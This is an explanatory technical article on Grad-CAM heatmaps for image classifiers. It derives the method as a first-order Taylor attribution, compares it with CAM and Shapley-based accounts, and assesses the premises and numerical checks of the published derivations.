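# Grad-CAM as a first-order Taylor approximation: what its heatmaps keep and what they discard

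## Class activation maps, Grad-CAM and the Taylor series

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier. Given a trained network, an image and a class, it produces a heatmap meant to mark the parts of the image that raised the network's score for that class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM* as a generalisation of class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that works only on networks of one particular design. Grad-CAM's formula can be derived from the Taylor series, the standard tool for approximating a complicated function by a sum of simpler terms. The derivation keeps only the simplest terms and takes them from a linear function that stands in for the network's later layers, so we can say fairly exactly what the heatmap leaves out.

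Grad-CAM is by far the most cited method of its family. Omae (2025), in *PCA- and SVM-Grad-CAM for Convolutional Neural Networks*, counted 31,032 Google Scholar citations for it on 18 July 2025, against 13,409 for CAM and 3,748 for Grad-CAM++, a later variant. Citations are a loose measure of use, but *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a 2026 systematic review, also found that Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of 76 uses of an explanation method. Researchers also apply it to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and lack the internal structure that Grad-CAM assumes. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, identified 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to these models, most of which don't fully explain how they adapted the formula.

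### The parts of an image classifier

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. A filter slides across the layer's input and, at every position, multiplies the values under it by its weights and adds up the products. These sums form a grid called the filter's feature map, and each number in it is an activation. Most networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A high activation means that the filter's pattern, perhaps an edge in an early layer or a dog's ear in a late one, occurs near the matching spot in the image.

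A^k is feature map (or channel) k of a chosen layer, and A^k_ij is its activation in row i and column j. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network used in many Grad-CAM experiments, has 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells each.

The head is everything between the chosen layer and the class score. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the head contains three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input through a separate weight. The head outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Grad-CAM uses the logit of the chosen class, written y here. The probability would be a less clear target because it depends on the logits of all the classes, so the probability of "cat" can rise merely because the logit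 of "dog" fell.

The partial derivative ∂y/∂A^k_ij measures how fast the logit changes when one activation changes and all the others stay fixed. If it equals 0.5, raising that activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005. The gradient is the collection of these derivatives, one for each activation in the layer. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient in a single backward pass through the head. The gradient describes how the logit responds to small changes from the activations the current image produces, but it is not guaranteed to predict the effect of large changes, such as removing an activation.

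### Class activation maps

CAM rests on a simple piece of algebra about one kind of head. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks whose last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by the mean of its cells. A single linear layer then turns the means into logits. If each map has Z cells, the mean of map k is

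F^k = (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

and the logit is

y = Σ_k w_k F^k

where w_k is the learned weight that connects map k to the chosen class. (Zhou and colleagues write F^k as a sum instead of a mean, which changes only the scale, and they set the layer's constant term to zero.) Both formulas are sums, so their order does not matter, and swapping them gives

y = (1/Z) Σ_ij ( Σ_k w_k A^k_ij )

The expression in the brackets has one value for each cell. That grid of values is the class activation map, and its mean is exactly the logit.

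For example, suppose there are two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. Map 1 has a 4 at top left and zeros elsewhere, and map 2 has a 2 in each bottom cell and zeros above, so both have a mean of 1. With weights of 3 and −1, the logit is 3 − 1 = 2. The class activation map has 12 at top left, 0 at top right and −2 in each bottom cell, and its mean is also 2.

The choice of pooling also affects what the network learns. Zhou and colleagues argue that average pooling encourages a network to respond to every part of an object that helps identify it, since each low activation lowers the mean, whereas max pooling depends only on the strongest response. They trained a version of GoogLeNet each way. Classification hardly differed, with the top prediction wrong for 35.0% of images under average pooling and 35.6% under max pooling. When the network was allowed five predictions of the class and its location,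 the error was 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling, a modest gap in the direction they predicted.

CAM's drawback is that it restricts the network's head. To use it on AlexNet and VGGnet, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers, add pooling and a new linear layer, and fine-tune the result on 1.3 million images. VGGnet's classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%, and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%. The map then explains the altered network rather than the original.

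### The Grad-CAM procedure

Selvaraju and colleagues replaced CAM's learned weight with a quantity that can be computed for any differentiable head, so Grad-CAM works without changing the network.

1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and a class.
2. Run the image through the network and store the layer's feature maps A^k and the logit y.
3. Backpropagate from the logit to the layer, which gives ∂y/∂A^k_ij for every cell of every map.
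4. Average these derivatives over each map. The result is one number per map, the channel weight: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij.
5. Multiply each map by its channel weight and add the maps up, cell by cell.
6. Apply a ReLU to the sum: L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).
7. Normalise L so that its values run from 0 to 1, and upsample it to the size of the image.

Suppose the two small feature maps from the CAM example now feed into a deeper head. Reading across the top row and then the bottom, the derivatives are 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 for map 1, and −0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.3 for map 2. The channel weights are the means, 0.5 and −0.2. The weighted sum is 4 × 0.5 = 2 at top left, 0 at top right and 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4 in each bottom cell. The ReLU sets the bottom row to 0 and normalising turns the 2 into a 1, so the heatmap has a single bright cell at top left. Grad-CAM computed that cell's value using map 1's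 average derivative of 0.5, although the derivative at that cell was 0.2.

Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between abstract content and spatial information. Deeper layers respond to more abstract content, such as object parts, but fully connected layers don't preserve position. In their examples, the maps located objects progressively worse at earlier layers.

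The Grad-CAM paper gives weaker reasons for averaging the derivatives. It describes the channel weight as a "partial linearization" of the head that captures a feature map's importance for the class, and on networks of CAM's design this weight matches CAM's up to a constant factor. The paper also tested the maximum derivative of each map in place of the mean. This raised the localization error from 59.65% to 59.96%, and the paper suggests that a maximum is less robust to noise. A difference of 0.31 percentage points is weak evidence for the mean. More importantly, both versions reduce each map's derivatives to one number, and the published comparisons include no version that keeps a separate derivative for each cell.

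Removing the ReLU had a clearer effect on the same measure, raising the error to 74.98%. Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to show only features with a positive influence on the class. They reasoned that negative cells probably belong to other categories in the image.

Step 7 changes only the display, but it affects how viewers interpret the map. Normalising removes the map's absolute size, so a map that peaks at 2 and one that peaks at 0.002 can look identical. When a 14 × 14 map is upsampled to cover an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell stands for a block of 16 × 16 pixels. The smooth contours of a typical heatmap come from interpolation between cells, which adds no finer information about the network.

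### Explaining a prediction and locating an object

The error rates above come from a localisation test. The tester discards every part of the heatmap below some fraction of its maximum (15% for Grad-CAM), draws a box around the largest region that remains, and compares it with a box that a person drew around the object. This test is sensible for someone who wants to find objects without paying for hand-drawn training boxes, but it is a poor test of an explanation. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on such methods, distinguishes localisation, which is agreement with boxes, masks or expert annotations, from faithfulness, which is whether the highlighted evidence mattered to the model's output. A faithful map shows what the network used, even if a person would point to something else.

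An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows that a heatmap can be informative about a model even when it misses the features a person would expect. They fine-tuned VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each class from an image search engine. The classifier did well on validation images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so a face was a useful clue to the label. The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set while holding the size of each class constant. Accuracy on a more balanced test set reached 90%, and the new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. A grader who scored the original maps by their overlap with medical clothing would have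 given them low scores, but the improvement after retraining suggests that the classifier had been relying on faces and hairstyles, as those maps indicated.

The opposite error is harder to notice. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a map that highlights only the cow will score well at localisation but will be a false explanation of the network's prediction.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness more directly by covering patches of an image, recording how the class score changed, and comparing the resulting map with the heatmap. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation, which would be 1 if the patches had the same order in both maps, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. Both correlations are weak, though covering patches is only one way to measure what a network used.

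### Attribution and the Taylor series

Attribution makes "what the network used" more precise by giving each input variable of a function a number for its contribution to the output. The variables can be pixels or, as in Grad-CAM, the activations of one layer. Each contribution is measured against a baseline, a reference value that represents the variable's absence. For activations, the obvious baseline is zero, the value a ReLU outputs when a filter does not match its input.

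The Taylor series links contributions to derivatives. For a function of one variable, it starts from the value at some expansion point x₀ and adds corrections:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + f′(x₀)(x − x₀) + ½ f″(x₀)(x − x₀)² + …

The term with the first derivative is the first-order term, and dropping the higher-order terms replaces the curve with its tangent line at x₀. For f(x) = x² and x₀ = 1, the first-order approximation at x = 1.1 is 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2, close to the true value of 1.21. At x = 3 the approximation is 5, but the true value is 9.

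With two variables there are more derivatives to track, including a mixed derivative that describes how the variables act together. The general formula appears in Brown University's *Taylor Series*. For variables a and b and an expansion point of (0, 0), it reads

f(a, b) ≈ f(0, 0) + f_a a + f_b b + ½ f_aa a² + f_ab ab + ½ f_bb b²

Here f_a is the derivative of f with respect to a, f_ab is the derivative with respect to a and then b, and all derivatives are evaluated at (0, 0).

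Now let f(a, b) = 3a + 2ab. The derivative with respect to a is 3 + 2b, which equals 3 at the expansion point. The derivative with respect to b is 2a, which equals 0 there. The mixed derivative is 2 and the remaining terms vanish, so the series is exactly 3a + 2ab. The term 3a is an independent effect because it involves only one variable, while 2ab is an interaction effect because it involves both and disappears when either is zero.

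This vocabulary comes from *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023). Their example is a scene classifier whose score for "study room" is 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. A book alone gives a score of 3, a desk and a lamp without a book give 0, and all three objects together give 5.

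When a = b = 1, the simpler function outputs 5. The first-order terms assign 3 to a and 0 to b, omitting the remaining 2, even though removing b cuts the output from 5 to 3. Attribution methods differ in how they handle this 2, which a and b produce jointly. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, splits it equally, so a receives 4 and b receives 1. Occlusion sets one variable at a time to its baseline and records the drop, which gives a 5 and b 2, for a total of 7 when the output is only 5. Deng and colleagues hold that an independent effect should go entirely to its own variable, and that an interaction effect should go in full, and only, to the variables that take part in it. By that standard, occlusion is wrong to count the joint 2 twice, and first-order attribution is wrong to leave it out.

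Stopping at first order discards the higher-order parts of independent effects as well as the interaction effects. For example, a² involves only a, so it belongs to a's independent effect, but it is a second-order term and is dropped. The Taylor series also does not strictly apply to ReLU networks, because a ReLU has no derivative at zero. Deng and colleagues instead analyze networks with softplus, a smooth approximation to the ReLU.

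In each cell, Grad-CAM adds up the products α_k × A^k_ij. Each product has the form of a first-order Taylor term, a slope multiplied by an activation's distance from zero. But the slope α_k is an average over the whole feature map, and backpropagation evaluates it at the image's own activations, whereas a Taylor expansion around zero would need the slope at zero.

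## How Grad-CAM's formula follows from a first-order expansion

Both mismatches disappear if we expand a simpler function instead of the head. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so its slope at the image's activations is also its slope at zero. If it also depends on each feature map only through the map's mean, all the cells in a map share one slope. Deng and colleagues derive Grad-CAM from such a function in Theorem 6 of their paper on fourteen attribution methods. The algebra is short, but the function needs more scrutiny because the result describes the real network only as well as the function does.

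### Attribution as a division of Taylor terms

A Taylor series in n variables has one term for every combination of derivatives. Deng and colleagues label each term with a degree vector κ = [κ_1, …, κ_n], whose entries count how often the term differentiates with respect to each variable. If variable x_i has the baseline r_i, the term is

I(κ) = 1/(κ_1! ⋯ κ_n!) × D_κ f(r) × (x_1 − r_1)^κ_1 ⋯ (x_n − r_n)^κ_n

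where D_κ f(r) is the corresponding derivative of f at the baseline. The entries of κ add up to the order of the term. For two variables a and b with a baseline of zero, [1, 0] labels the first-order term f_a a, [1, 1] labels f_ab ab, and [0, 2] labels ½ f_bb b².

A degree vector with a single nonzero entry marks an independent effect, and one with two or more nonzero entries marks an interaction effect.

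Let ψ(i) be the sum of all the terms that involve variable i alone, and J(S) the sum of all the terms that involve exactly the variables in a set S. Every term falls into one of these groups, so

f(x) = f(r) + Σ_i ψ(i) + Σ_S J(S)

where S runs over all sets of two or more variables. A series that stops at some finite order leaves an approximation error as well.

The interaction effects do not depend on derivatives as heavily as this definition suggests. Deng and colleagues prove that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that compares the function's outputs with different variables at their baselines. For two variables it is

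J({a, b}) = f(a, b) − f(a, 0) − f(0, b) + f(0, 0)

For f(a, b) = 3a + 2ab at a = b = 1, the dividend is 5 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 2, the value of the term 2ab. The dividend is also defined for a ReLU network, even though the Taylor series strictly is not.

Attribution then becomes a matter of division. Each variable receives some share of each effect:

a_i = Σ_j w_ij ψ(j) + Σ_S w_iS J(S)

Here w_ij is the fraction of variable j's independent effect that goes to variable i, and w_iS is the fraction of the interaction effect of S that goes to i. According to the paper, all fourteen methods fit this formula and differ only in their fractions. For the term x_1² x_2 x_3², the Shapley value gives each variable a third. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input. It divides the term in proportion to each variable's exponent, so x_1 and x_3 get two fifths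 each and x_2 gets one fifth.

Some methods apply different fractions to different terms of the same variable. Gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by its derivative, gives a variable only its first-order term. The paper's summary of the fourteen methods lists the same entry for Grad-CAM.

### Theorem 6, step by step

The variables in the expansion are the individual activations of the chosen layer. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 × 14 × 14 = 100,352 activations. Deng and colleagues omit Grad-CAM's final ReLU to simplify the analysis, which leaves the weighted sum Σ_k α_k A^k_ij to derive.

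Step 1 replaces the head with the linear stand-in:

y ≈ g(F) = Σ_k (∂y/∂F^k) F^k

As before, F^k is the mean of map k. The head of a network like VGG-16 takes the map's cells as separate inputs, not their mean, so ∂y/∂F^k needs interpretation. In the proof, this coefficient is Z α_k, the sum of the logit's derivatives over all Z cells of the map. It can be interpreted as the logit's sensitivity to a uniform increase across the map. If every cell rises by a small amount t, the mean also rises by t, and the logit changes by about t × Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij, which is t × Z α_k. The proof includes an error term, ε, but gives no estimate of its size.

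Step 2 writes out the mean:

g = Σ_k Z α_k × (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij = Σ_k Σ_ij α_k A^k_ij

The factor Z cancels, so the stand-in becomes a weighted sum of activations in which every activation of map k has weight α_k.

Step 3 differentiates with respect to one activation:

∂g/∂A^k_ij = α_k

Step 4 forms the Taylor term whose degree vector has a 1 for A^k_ij and a 0 for every other activation. With a baseline of zero, it is

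α_k × (A^k_ij − 0) = α_k A^k_ij

Step 5 sums the terms of all channels at one position, which gives Σ_k α_k A^k_ij, Grad-CAM's map before the ReLU. The higher-order terms of g are all zero because g is linear.

In the running example, the channel weights are 0.5 and −0.2 and both maps have a mean of 1. The stand-in's output is 4 × 0.5 × 1 + 4 × (−0.2) × 1 = 1.2. The Taylor terms, 2 for the top left cell and −0.4 for each bottom cell, also add up to 1.2.

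Step 3 requires α_k to be constant. Grad-CAM computes α_k from the gradient at the current image, and the linear approximation uses that value for all activations. In a head with nonlinear layers, the gradient generally changes with the activations, so each image has its own approximation.

Step 1 is the weak point. Deng and colleagues support the stand-in only by citing Selvaraju and colleagues as having proved that Grad-CAM explains a network as this linear model. But that proof concerns networks in which global average pooling and a single linear layer follow the feature maps. For any other head, the stand-in is an assumption, and the theorem establishes only that Grad-CAM would be a first-order attribution if that assumption held.

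### The case where the derivation is exact

On networks of CAM's design, the stand-in and the head are the same function apart from a constant. Let the logit be

y = Σ_k w_k F^k + c

where c is the linear layer's constant term, or bias. Raising one cell of map k by a small amount raises the mean by 1/Z of that amount, so

∂y/∂A^k_ij = w_k / Z

This derivative is the same in every cell of the map. Averaging it over the cells changes nothing, and the channel weight is α_k = w_k / Z. Grad-CAM's weighted sum is therefore

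Σ_k α_k A^k_ij = (1/Z) Σ_k w_k A^k_ij

which is the class activation map divided by Z. Since Z is positive, the division does not change which cells the ReLU removes, and normalising the map cancels it. Adding up the terms over all cells gives

Σ_ij Σ_k α_k A^k_ij = Σ_k w_k F^k = y − c

so the terms account for the whole logit except the bias, which belongs to no cell.

The earlier CAM example had weights of 3 and −1, a logit of 2 and a class activation map of 12, 0, −2 and −2. Grad-CAM's channel weights for the same example are 3/4 and −1/4, so its values before the ReLU are a quarter of CAM's, or 3, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. These values add up to the logit, 2.

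This case is common because ResNets, a widely used family of image classifiers, end in global average pooling and one linear layer. But the equality holds only for the layer directly before the pooling. For earlier layers, the head also includes convolutions and ReLUs, so the stand-in is an approximation.

There is also an intermediate case, in which pooling comes first but several nonlinear layers follow it. An earlier version of the framework starts from there. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), the logit is a function h of the channel means, which the proof expands as

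y = h(0) + Σ_k (∂y/∂F^k) F^k + ε

This version first assigns each channel a contribution, α_k Σ_ij A^k_ij, and then divides it among the cells. Because h depends only on the means, all the cells of a map still have the same derivative, so averaging the derivatives loses no information. The error ε comes entirely from h's curvature, including interactions between channels.

The proof treats this as the general case, but the logit can be written as a function h of the means only if the head starts with pooling. In VGG-16, each cell reaches the fully connected layers through its own weights, so moving an activation to another cell can change the logit without changing any mean. The running example must have a head like VGG-16's, since the derivatives in map 1 range from 0.2 to 0.6.

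| Head after the chosen layer | Derivatives within one map | What the stand-in misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling, then one linear layer | Equal | Only the bias |
| Pooling, then nonlinear layers | Equal | The bias and the higher-order effects of the channel means |
| No pooling at the start, as in VGG-16 | Can differ from cell to cell | All of these, and differences between cells |

### A derivation from game theory

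*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) approaches the formula differently, by expanding the real head. It treats a prediction as a cooperative game, which consists of a set of players and a utility function that gives the payoff of every group of players. Each player is a cell, meaning the activations of all the channels at one position. The utility of a group is the network's output when the activations of the cells outside the group are set to zero.

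The Shapley value of a cell is the average change in utility when that cell joins a group, taken over all the orders in which the cells could join. A layer of 14 × 14 cells has 2^196 possible groups, or about 10^59, so nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network by trying every group. Cai approximates the utility by its first-order Taylor expansion at the image's own activations. For cell (i, j), let

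s_ij = Σ_k (∂y/∂A^k_ij) A^k_ij

Under the approximation, removing cell (i, j) lowers the output by s_ij, and the utility of any group of cells is the full output minus the s values of the missing cells. Adding cell (i, j) to any group therefore raises the utility by s_ij. The cell's Shapley value is the average of this rise over all orders in which the cells can be added, so it is also s_ij.

The result is the gradient-times-activation map that HiResCAM displays. It multiplies each activation by the derivative at its own cell, so it is not yet Grad-CAM. In the running example, the top left cell gets 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and each bottom cell gets 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6, for a total of −0.4. Grad-CAM's terms for the same image and head are 2, −0.4 and −0.4, for a total of 1.2. Both are first-order accounts of the same prediction, but their totals have opposite signs, and only Grad-CAM's indicates that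 the activations raise the logit overall.

Replacing each derivative in this map with the mean derivative over its feature map gives Grad-CAM. Cai's Theorem 1 covers both methods, but derives only the gradient-times-activation map from the linearised game. It includes Grad-CAM by definition, as a member of a second type of explainer whose weights are averages. Cai justifies averaging on the grounds that gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, whereas activations preserve the layout of the image, so a method might benefit from relying more on the activations. This practical argument may be sound, but Cai accepts that the averaged map may no longer give Shapley values. The two maps coincide when the chosen layer feeds straight into global average pooling.

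The Shapley values of all players must add up to the utility of the full group minus that of the empty one. The s values satisfy this rule for the linearised output, but they need not add up to the change in the actual logit. A second theorem in the same paper adds second-order terms, which reduce the difference.

If the utility in Cai's game is the stand-in g instead of the network's output, a cell adds exactly Σ_k α_k A^k_ij to any group it joins. Grad-CAM's map before the ReLU therefore consists of the exact Shapley values of that game. Cai and Deng's group thus agree on how to divide a linear function among its inputs, but differ on whether to represent the head by its tangent at the image's activations or by a version of that tangent with one slope per feature map.

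### The premises of the derivation

Theorem 6 relies on five premises.

1. The variables are the activations of one layer. The Taylor terms describe the head, and they leave unexplained how earlier layers turned pixels into activations. Stretching the map over the image assumes that each cell stands for the patch of pixels beneath it.
2. The linear stand-in g replaces the head. This gives all the cells of a feature map the same slope, and it removes every interaction effect and every higher-order independent effect.
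3. The baseline is zero for every activation. A cell's term in a given channel is proportional to its activation, so an inactive cell gets no credit or blame from that channel, even if the logit is very sensitive to it.
4. The output is the logit. In the exact case, the logit is linear in the channel means but the probability is not, because of the softmax. Terms computed from the probability would therefore not add up to it, even on a ResNet.
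5. The derivation stops before the final ReLU. The displayed map does not keep the sum of the Taylor terms. In the running example, the terms add up to 1.2 but the displayed cells add up to 2 before normalising.

A user can accept premises 1, 4 and 5 as definitions of what the map represents. The zero baseline is a convention with some justification for layers that end in a ReLU. Premise 2 is a claim about how the network computes its output, so it can be false, and one could measure its error for a given network and image.

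### Three principles and a changed verdict

Deng and colleagues use their framework to grade the fourteen methods on three principles. The first is that the terms a method uses should cover nearly all of the network's output, which keeps the approximation error low. The other two are the rules given earlier for dividing effects. A method should allocate no part of an effect to unrelated variables, and it should allocate every effect completely.

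Six methods satisfy all three principles, among them the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM fails only the principle on approximation error, because it uses only first-order terms. The same is true of Gradient × input. According to the paper, meeting the principles does not make a method ideal, since there are other ways to judge an attribution.

Grad-CAM's two passes are weaker than they look. Taken literally, the principle of complete allocation covers every Taylor term of the network, including the interaction effects, which Grad-CAM doesn't allocate. Grad-CAM passes only if the principle is limited to the terms a method uses and the omitted terms count as approximation error. The pass on unrelated variables also applies to the stand-in g, where each activation receives exactly its own term. In the real head, a cell whose own derivative is zero can still receive credit, because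 its channel weight includes the derivatives of other cells.

The assessment of approximation error also reversed between versions of the framework. The first version, *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020), covered seven methods and left out Grad-CAM. Its principles were low approximation error, correct assignment of terms, and an unbiased baseline. The baseline matters for images because white pixels are far from a black baseline and black pixels are close to it, so an attribution method will tend to highlight white areas even when the object is black.

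When Deng and colleagues added Grad-CAM in 2021, they judged that it satisfied all three principles and recommended it for coarse attribution in convolutional networks. They argued that Grad-CAM explains only the classifier at the end of the network, and that a first-order expansion approximates this small module much better than it does the whole network. They offered no separate argument that Grad-CAM's zero baseline was unbiased. In 2023 they dropped the baseline principle and judged that Grad-CAM failed the principle of low approximation error.

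Neither verdict is right for every network. The favourable 2021 judgement is correct about the approximation error at a ResNet's last convolutional layer, where that error is zero. The later judgement is safer for VGG-16, because its head is nonlinear. The 2021 argument establishes that the relevant error is the head's rather than the whole network's, a distinction the 2023 grading doesn't account for. Neither paper reports the size of this error for any real classifier.

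### What the numerical checks cover

Deng and colleagues checked some of their theorems numerically. They computed attributions in the ordinary way and again from first- and second-order Taylor terms, then measured the difference as a percentage of the ordinary result. The models were a second-order polynomial and a network of three fully connected layers with sigmoid activations, a smooth alternative to the ReLU. Both were trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The differences were at most 0.16% for the polynomial and 2.69% for the network.

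The check covered seven methods, but not Grad-CAM. The paper explains why it omits methods that pass attributions backwards layer by layer, but not why it omits Grad-CAM. The tested method closest to Grad-CAM is gradient × input, which had a difference of exactly zero on both models. That result adds little information, because the theorem for gradient × input only restates the method's definition as a Taylor term.

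A similar test of Theorem 6 would have been just as uninformative, because Grad-CAM's formula follows from g by algebra and the test would succeed for any network. A useful experiment would compare g with the logit, for instance by setting groups of activations to zero and recording how well each α_k A^k_ij predicts the change.

The choice of baseline also limits what the low percentages imply. The baseline was the input plus random noise, so it was probably much closer to the input than an all-zero baseline would be. A Taylor series with few terms is most accurate over short distances, and Grad-CAM's derivation has to cover the full distance from the image's activations to zero.

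The 2020 experiments included a convolutional network, and the results were much worse. Deng and colleagues again compared ordinary attributions with second-order reconstructions, using a somewhat different percentage measure and about 3,000 images. This table omits gradient × input because its difference was again zero throughout.

| Method | Polynomial | Three-layer fully connected network | Three-layer convolutional network |
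|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of single pixels | 0 | 0.05% | 13.17% |
| Occlusion of 2 × 2 patches | 0 | 0.35% | 21.22% |
| Occlusion of 4 × 4 patches | 0 | 2.00% | 35.93% |
| DeepLIFT | 0 | 2.35% | 32.76% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.12% | 3.50% | 40.29% |

The authors attribute the large differences to the Taylor series, not to their theorems. The second-order expansion's average error, as a fraction of the change in output, was 0.084 for the fully connected network and 0.420 for the convolutional one. For Integrated Gradients on the convolutional network, the difference in attributions also correlated with the expansion error (0.72), which supports their explanation.

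These figures lend some indirect support to the 2021 claim that a fully connected classifier is easier to approximate than a convolutional network. The support is only indirect because the expansions were second-order and started from the pixels of tiny images. The figures also show that even a three-layer convolutional network can be far from quadratic, let alone linear. This matters when someone applies Grad-CAM to an early or middle layer, because the head then includes convolutional layers.

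Both papers also tested whether methods that satisfy more of the principles score better on two other measures. One was infidelity, the average squared difference between the output change that an attribution predicts and the change that occurs when part of the image is removed. The other, which measures localisation rather than faithfulness, was the share of an object's bounding box that the top-ranked pixels cover. In 2023, Deng and colleagues found that methods satisfying all three principles usually had lower infidelity and located objects "a bit better on average".

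Deng and colleagues tested a first-order method more directly in their 2020 paper by comparing the infidelity of first-order and second-order Taylor attributions on the same convolutional networks. Adding the second-order terms improved the predictions, lowering infidelity from 0.48 to 0.27 on a network with sigmoid activations and from 0.84 to 0.75 on one with softplus. The improvement was much smaller on the softplus network, which is closer to a ReLU network than the sigmoid one is.

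## Joint effects, saturation and the choice of expansion point

Deng and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM and gradient × input use only independent effects, so a variable gets no credit for what it does jointly with others. This is trivially true for the linear approximation, which has no joint effects. For a real head, whether it is true depends on where we take the derivatives.

That place is the expansion point, which is easy to confuse with the baseline. The baseline represents a variable's absence and so determines which change in the output needs explaining, while the expansion point is where we measure the slopes. A Taylor series can start at the baseline and predict the output at the image, or do the reverse. For any polynomial, the two series agree on the total change once they include enough terms, but they divide it differently among their terms.

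In the examples that follow, every feature map has a single cell, so the channel weight is the derivative at that cell and Grad-CAM's terms are the same as those of gradient × input applied to the layer. The errors therefore come from the derivatives, not from averaging them.

### Two expansion points in one theorem

In the 2023 framework, the first-order independent effect of variable i with a zero baseline is f_i(0) x_i, where f_i is the derivative with respect to x_i. But backpropagation computes f_i(x), the slope at the actual input. To connect the two, Deng and colleagues expand the function around the input in their proof for gradient × input:

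f(0) ≈ f(x) − Σ_i f_i(x) x_i

Moving the sum to the other side gives f(x) ≈ f(0) + Σ_i f_i(x) x_i. The proof then equates f_i(x) x_i with the independent effect, although the definition of that effect uses f_i(0). The two are equal if the slope is the same at x and at 0, as in a linear function, but usually not otherwise. On a charitable reading, the theorem describes the linear model that gradient × input implicitly substitutes for the network, in which case it has the same limitation as Theorem 6.

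The 2020 version of the framework had no such mismatch, because Deng and colleagues expanded around the input by default. In 2023 they moved the expansion point to the baseline, which they called "more standard", and this reversed their account of occlusion. They had criticised occlusion in 2020 for capturing only independent terms and leaving out interactions. Their 2023 criticism was that it counts interaction effects repeatedly, because it gives each variable the whole of every interaction effect it takes part in.

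Each account is correct for its own expansion point. In the study-room example, the score is 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, and removing the book from a scene with all three objects lowers the score from 5 to 0. Around the input, the score is linear in the book variable, with a slope of 5, so the whole drop is a first-order term. Around the zero baseline, 3 of the 5 is the book's independent effect and 2 is its interaction effect with the desk and lamp.

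With the expansion around the baseline, a variable's independent effect is the effect it has when the other variables are absent, which matches the ordinary meaning of "independent". The proof that interaction effects equal Harsanyi dividends also depends on this choice, because every term containing a variable must vanish when that variable is set to its baseline value. This happens only if the series is written in terms of distances from the baseline.

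The numerical check in the 2023 paper also appears to mix the two points. The paper's baseline is a noisy copy of the input, and on a nonlinear network the slope there would generally differ from the slope at the input. A Taylor term computed by the paper's definition should therefore not reproduce gradient × input exactly. The reported difference of exactly zero suggests that the check used the slope at the input for both quantities.

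### Counting joint effects more than once

For a polynomial, we can say exactly what gradient × input contains. Take a single term I = c × x_1^κ_1 ⋯ x_n^κ_n. Differentiating it with respect to x_i brings down a factor of κ_i and lowers the exponent by one, and multiplying by x_i restores the exponent. The result is κ_i × I. With a zero baseline, adding up all the terms gives

x_i f_i(x) = Σ_κ κ_i I(κ)

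Every term that contains x_i appears in this sum, including the interaction terms. Gradient × input therefore keeps joint effects, each multiplied by the degree of x_i in that term. Summing over all variables counts a second-order term twice and a third-order term three times.

When every variable in the study-room score is 1, the slope is 3 + 2 = 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and the lamp.

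| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order terms at the zero baseline | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gradient × input | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Removing one object at a time | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |

The output is 5, so the first-order terms at the baseline omit the joint effect and gradient × input counts it three times. The higher-order terms of the expansion around the input would correct the gradient × input total. The second-order terms subtract 6 and the third-order term adds 2, giving 9 − 6 + 2 = 5.

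Gradient × input and occlusion agree here because no variable has an exponent above 1, so the score changes linearly with each variable. Deng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that gradient × input satisfies complete allocation and occlusion does not. If methods are judged by how they divide the real function's output, the two should receive the same verdict on this example.

Integrated Gradients avoids the repeated counting by averaging derivatives along the path. At a fraction t of the path, the derivative of a term of order n is t^(n−1) times the derivative at the input. The average of t^(n−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/n, which cancels the n-fold count, so each variable receives κ_i/n of the term. In the study-room example, this gives the same values as the Shapley rule because the three exponents are equal.

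### What the zero baseline contributes

With a baseline r, the first-order term for an activation A is the slope times (A − r). For the same network and image, an activation of 2 with a slope of 0.5 contributes 1 when the baseline is 0, but −0.5 when the baseline is 3. A baseline of 0 compares the activation with a missing feature, while a baseline of 3 might compare it with the average image.

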